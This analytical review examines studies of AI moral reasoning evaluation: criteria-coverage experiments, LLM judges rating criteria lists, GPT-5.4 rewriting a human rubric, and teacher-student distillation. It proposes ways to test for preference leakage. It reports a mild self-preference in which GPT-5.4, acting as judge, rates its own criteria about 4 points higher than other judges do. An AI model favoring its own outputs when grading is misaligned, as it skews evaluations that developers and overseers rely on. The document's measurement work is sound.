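Zhu and Lazar argue that grading open-ended answers against human criteria makes models look worse at moral reasoning than they are. In their first experiment, models wrote their own lists of criteria, and GPT-oss-120b checked whether each human criterion made the same point as an item on the model's list. The lists from three leading models covered 83.6% to 89.0% of the human criteria by weight, while the same models' open-ended answers scored 68% to 72%.

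The result is good evidence that models can name most of what the experts thought important. However, the test may have been easy, because a Llama model with only 3 billion parameters covered 81.2%. The scoring does not penalize irrelevant entries, and general entries such as "considers the consequences for everyone involved" may match many human criteria. Comparing each human list with a model's list for a different dilemma would show how much coverage comes from entries that would fit any dilemma.

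In the second experiment, GPT-5.4 compared the human list of criteria with a model's list for the same dilemma and named the criteria that appeared on only one of them. It did this for eleven models, including itself, and helped identify 5,748 criteria unique to models and 2,542 unique to humans, a ratio of 2.26. GPT-5.4's own lists had by far the highest ratio, 4.44.

A judge might well rate its own points as distinct and important, but Zhu and Lazar included a safeguard that limits this. A separate embedding model turned each criterion into a list of numbers so that a program could measure how similar two criteria were. A criterion counted as unique only if nothing on the other side passed a similarity threshold of 0.70 and GPT-5.4, without seeing the similarity results, had put it on the same side. GPT-5.4 therefore couldn't count one of its own criteria as unique if the human list contained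 a close match in wording. Zhu and Lazar also chose the 100 dilemmas where the human lists seemed to have the most unique points, which should have favored the humans.

A criterion counted only if it passed both the similarity measure and GPT-5.4's judgment, a safeguard that works better against some errors than others. Across all 500 dilemmas, the similarity measure alone found no close human match for 83% of the models' points, so most were already eligible and the final count depended largely on GPT-5.4's decisions. The measure also can't restore a human point that GPT-5.4 wrongly dismissed as already covered by its own list.

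List length could also explain GPT-5.4's ratio. The table compares five of the eleven models. The lengths come from a different sample of 100 dilemmas, so the last column is approximate.

| Model | Criteria written for 100 dilemmas | Unique to the model | Unique to humans | Ratio | Unique per 100 written |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 3,619 | 741 | 167 | 4.44 | 20 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2,827 | 492 | 171 | 2.88 | 17 |
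| DeepSeek V3.2 Exp | 2,551 | 544 | 228 | 2.39 | 21 |
| Qwen 3.5 397B | 2,445 | 551 | 254 | 2.17 | 23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2,288 | 418 | 256 | 1.63 | 18 |

GPT-5.4 wrote about 36 criteria per dilemma, and the experts wrote about 23. Its list had an ordinary number of unique points for its length. A longer list also tends to cover more of the experts' points, which lowers the other half of the ratio. Length may therefore account for much of GPT-5.4's lead, but a long list can be thorough or padded. The ratio alone can't separate the list's merit from the judge's affinity for it. Separating them would require judges from other model families to repeat the comparison and people to decide which unique points were worth making.

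Many of the points that only models raised concern how to present an answer. Of these 5,748 points, 2,559 fell under "practical wisdom or framing", which includes connecting the reasoning to the conclusion and framing the dilemma in a balanced way. Models and humans had about the same number of unique points on consequences, harm and benefit (878 and 917). Zhu and Lazar acknowledge that some of the models' points may not count as substantive moral considerations. A developer who adopted a model's list as the standard would partly reward the way models already write.

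### A small self-preference among three judges

Zhu and Lazar ran a further check that can be used to look for self-preference directly, although they designed it for another purpose. Three judges assessed lists of criteria by 14 models and by the human experts, deciding whether each criterion was general enough to suit most good answers to its dilemma. Each row of the table gives the share of one source's criteria that passed.

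| Who wrote the criteria | Judge: Gemini 3.1 Pro | Judge: Kimi K2.5 | Judge: GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.0% | 95.6% | 71.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 78.9% | 92.7% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 87.9% | 97.8% | 79.3% |
| All 14 models together | 82.2% | 90.9% | 69.2% |
| Human experts | 56.6% | 70.1% | 52.1% |

GPT-5.4 was the strictest judge, so its self-preference has to be measured against its own average. It passed its own criteria 10.1 points more often than model-written criteria in general. The other two judges also rated GPT-5.4's criteria above their own averages, but by only 5.7 and 6.9 points. GPT-5.4 therefore favored its own criteria by about 4 points more than the other judges did. The same calculation gives about 5 points for Kimi and 2 for Gemini. GPT-5.4 did not favor its relative GPT-oss-120b, which it marked down more than the other judges did.

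These differences could reflect real disagreements about what "general" means, but mild self-preference would look the same. The differences are far too small to explain why all three judges put the human criteria last, 17 to 26 points behind the models' criteria. Either the experts wrote narrower criteria, or the three judges share a preference for how models write criteria. Some examples support the first explanation. One human criterion required an answer to say that refusing medication would leave "your therapist with an unclear path forward", which a good answer could easily omit.

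### Rewriting the human standard

Zhu and Lazar then had GPT-5.4 rewrite the human criteria it flagged as too narrow, with Gemini 3.1 Pro reviewing each change. The process changed 5,043 of the 11,450 criteria. The therapist criterion became a broader one about the practical implications of declining medication. The average score of thirteen models on the same answers rose from 70.9 to 89.3.

This again gives models a role in setting the standard, which human criteria had removed. The two models that made the changes don't seem to have benefited unfairly, since GPT-5.4's score rose by 19.6 points and Gemini 3.1 Pro's by 17.3, close to the average rise of 18.4.

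The larger problem for a developer is that the new criteria leave little room to measure improvement. Gemma 3 4B, a small model, scored 89.0 under the rewritten criteria, slightly above Gemini 3.1 Pro. On the changed criteria alone, the five models Zhu and Lazar examined scored between 94 and 97. Zhu and Lazar take this as evidence that the original wording hid the models' ability, but it could also mean that the rewritten criteria are too easy to meet. Rescoring the experts' deliberately weak, middling and strong essays under the new criteria would help to decide, because criteria that no longer separated them would be too lenient.

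### Students scored against existing labels

Chakraborty and colleagues scored their student against existing labels, without a model judge. The student was Llama-3.2-3B, and its teachers were Llama-3.3-70B and Mistral Large (123 billion parameters). Each scenario offered two options, and the test and training scenarios came from the same three datasets.

The table gives accuracy before training, with a prompt that asked the models to reason from first principles. This prompt led to the largest gains.

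| Dataset | Training scenarios | Student before training | Llama teacher | Mistral teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value Kaleidoscope | 40,000 | 55.6% | 78.9% | 78.0% |
| UniMoral | 882 | 62.9% | 74.3% | 74.7% |
| ETHICS (deontology) | 18,164 | 53.7% | 75.4% | 76.4% |

The student started 11 to 23 points behind its teachers. Training closed much of that gap, according to Chakraborty and colleagues' bar chart, and the student improved on every dataset with either teacher.

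Of the four results, this one is the cleanest evidence that a student improved, because it doesn't rely on a model judge. But it only shows improvement at choosing the labeled option. A student can choose that option for a bad reason, and the accuracy figures don't measure the quality of the written reasoning. The researchers illustrate the change in reasoning with selected examples, which can't show how common the change was.

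Before fine-tuning, the student scored barely above chance on two of the datasets, so part of its gain may come from learning the task's format or how often each option is correct. Training another copy on the labels alone would show how much the teachers' arguments contributed.

The labels also have limits as a moral standard. GPT-4 wrote the Value Kaleidoscope labels, and people then checked them. The two teachers come from other model families, but they may share some of GPT-4's errors. In UniMoral, each label records what a particular annotator chose, and the prompt includes their self-description. One annotator identified as a "people pleaser". Predicting that person's choice about exposing a polluting company is a different skill from working out what anyone in that position ought to do.

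### The comparison that is still missing

None of these four projects compares a generator's grades for its own student's moral reasoning with grades from outside judges or from people who don't know which model wrote each answer. *MoReBench* and Zhu and Lazar trained no students. Zhang and colleagues trained students on a judge's scores, without a generator's worked answers, and Chakraborty and colleagues used worked answers but no judge. Any estimate of preference leakage on moral questions therefore relies on results from other tasks, such as Li and colleagues' finding that leakage was greater on subjective questions.

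Most of the materials for a direct test of self-preference exist. Chakraborty and colleagues have two teachers from different families and a student of each, the arrangement Li and colleagues used to measure leakage. Each teacher and an unrelated judge could compare the two students' answers to the same scenarios. If each teacher favored its own student, the labels would show whether that student had chosen the right option more often.

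The labels couldn't show which student had reasoned better when both chose the same option. For those pairs, the researchers would need several people to compare the written arguments without knowing which teacher each student had learned from. They could then compare each student's answers from before and after training in the same way, since that is the result a developer usually wants to report.
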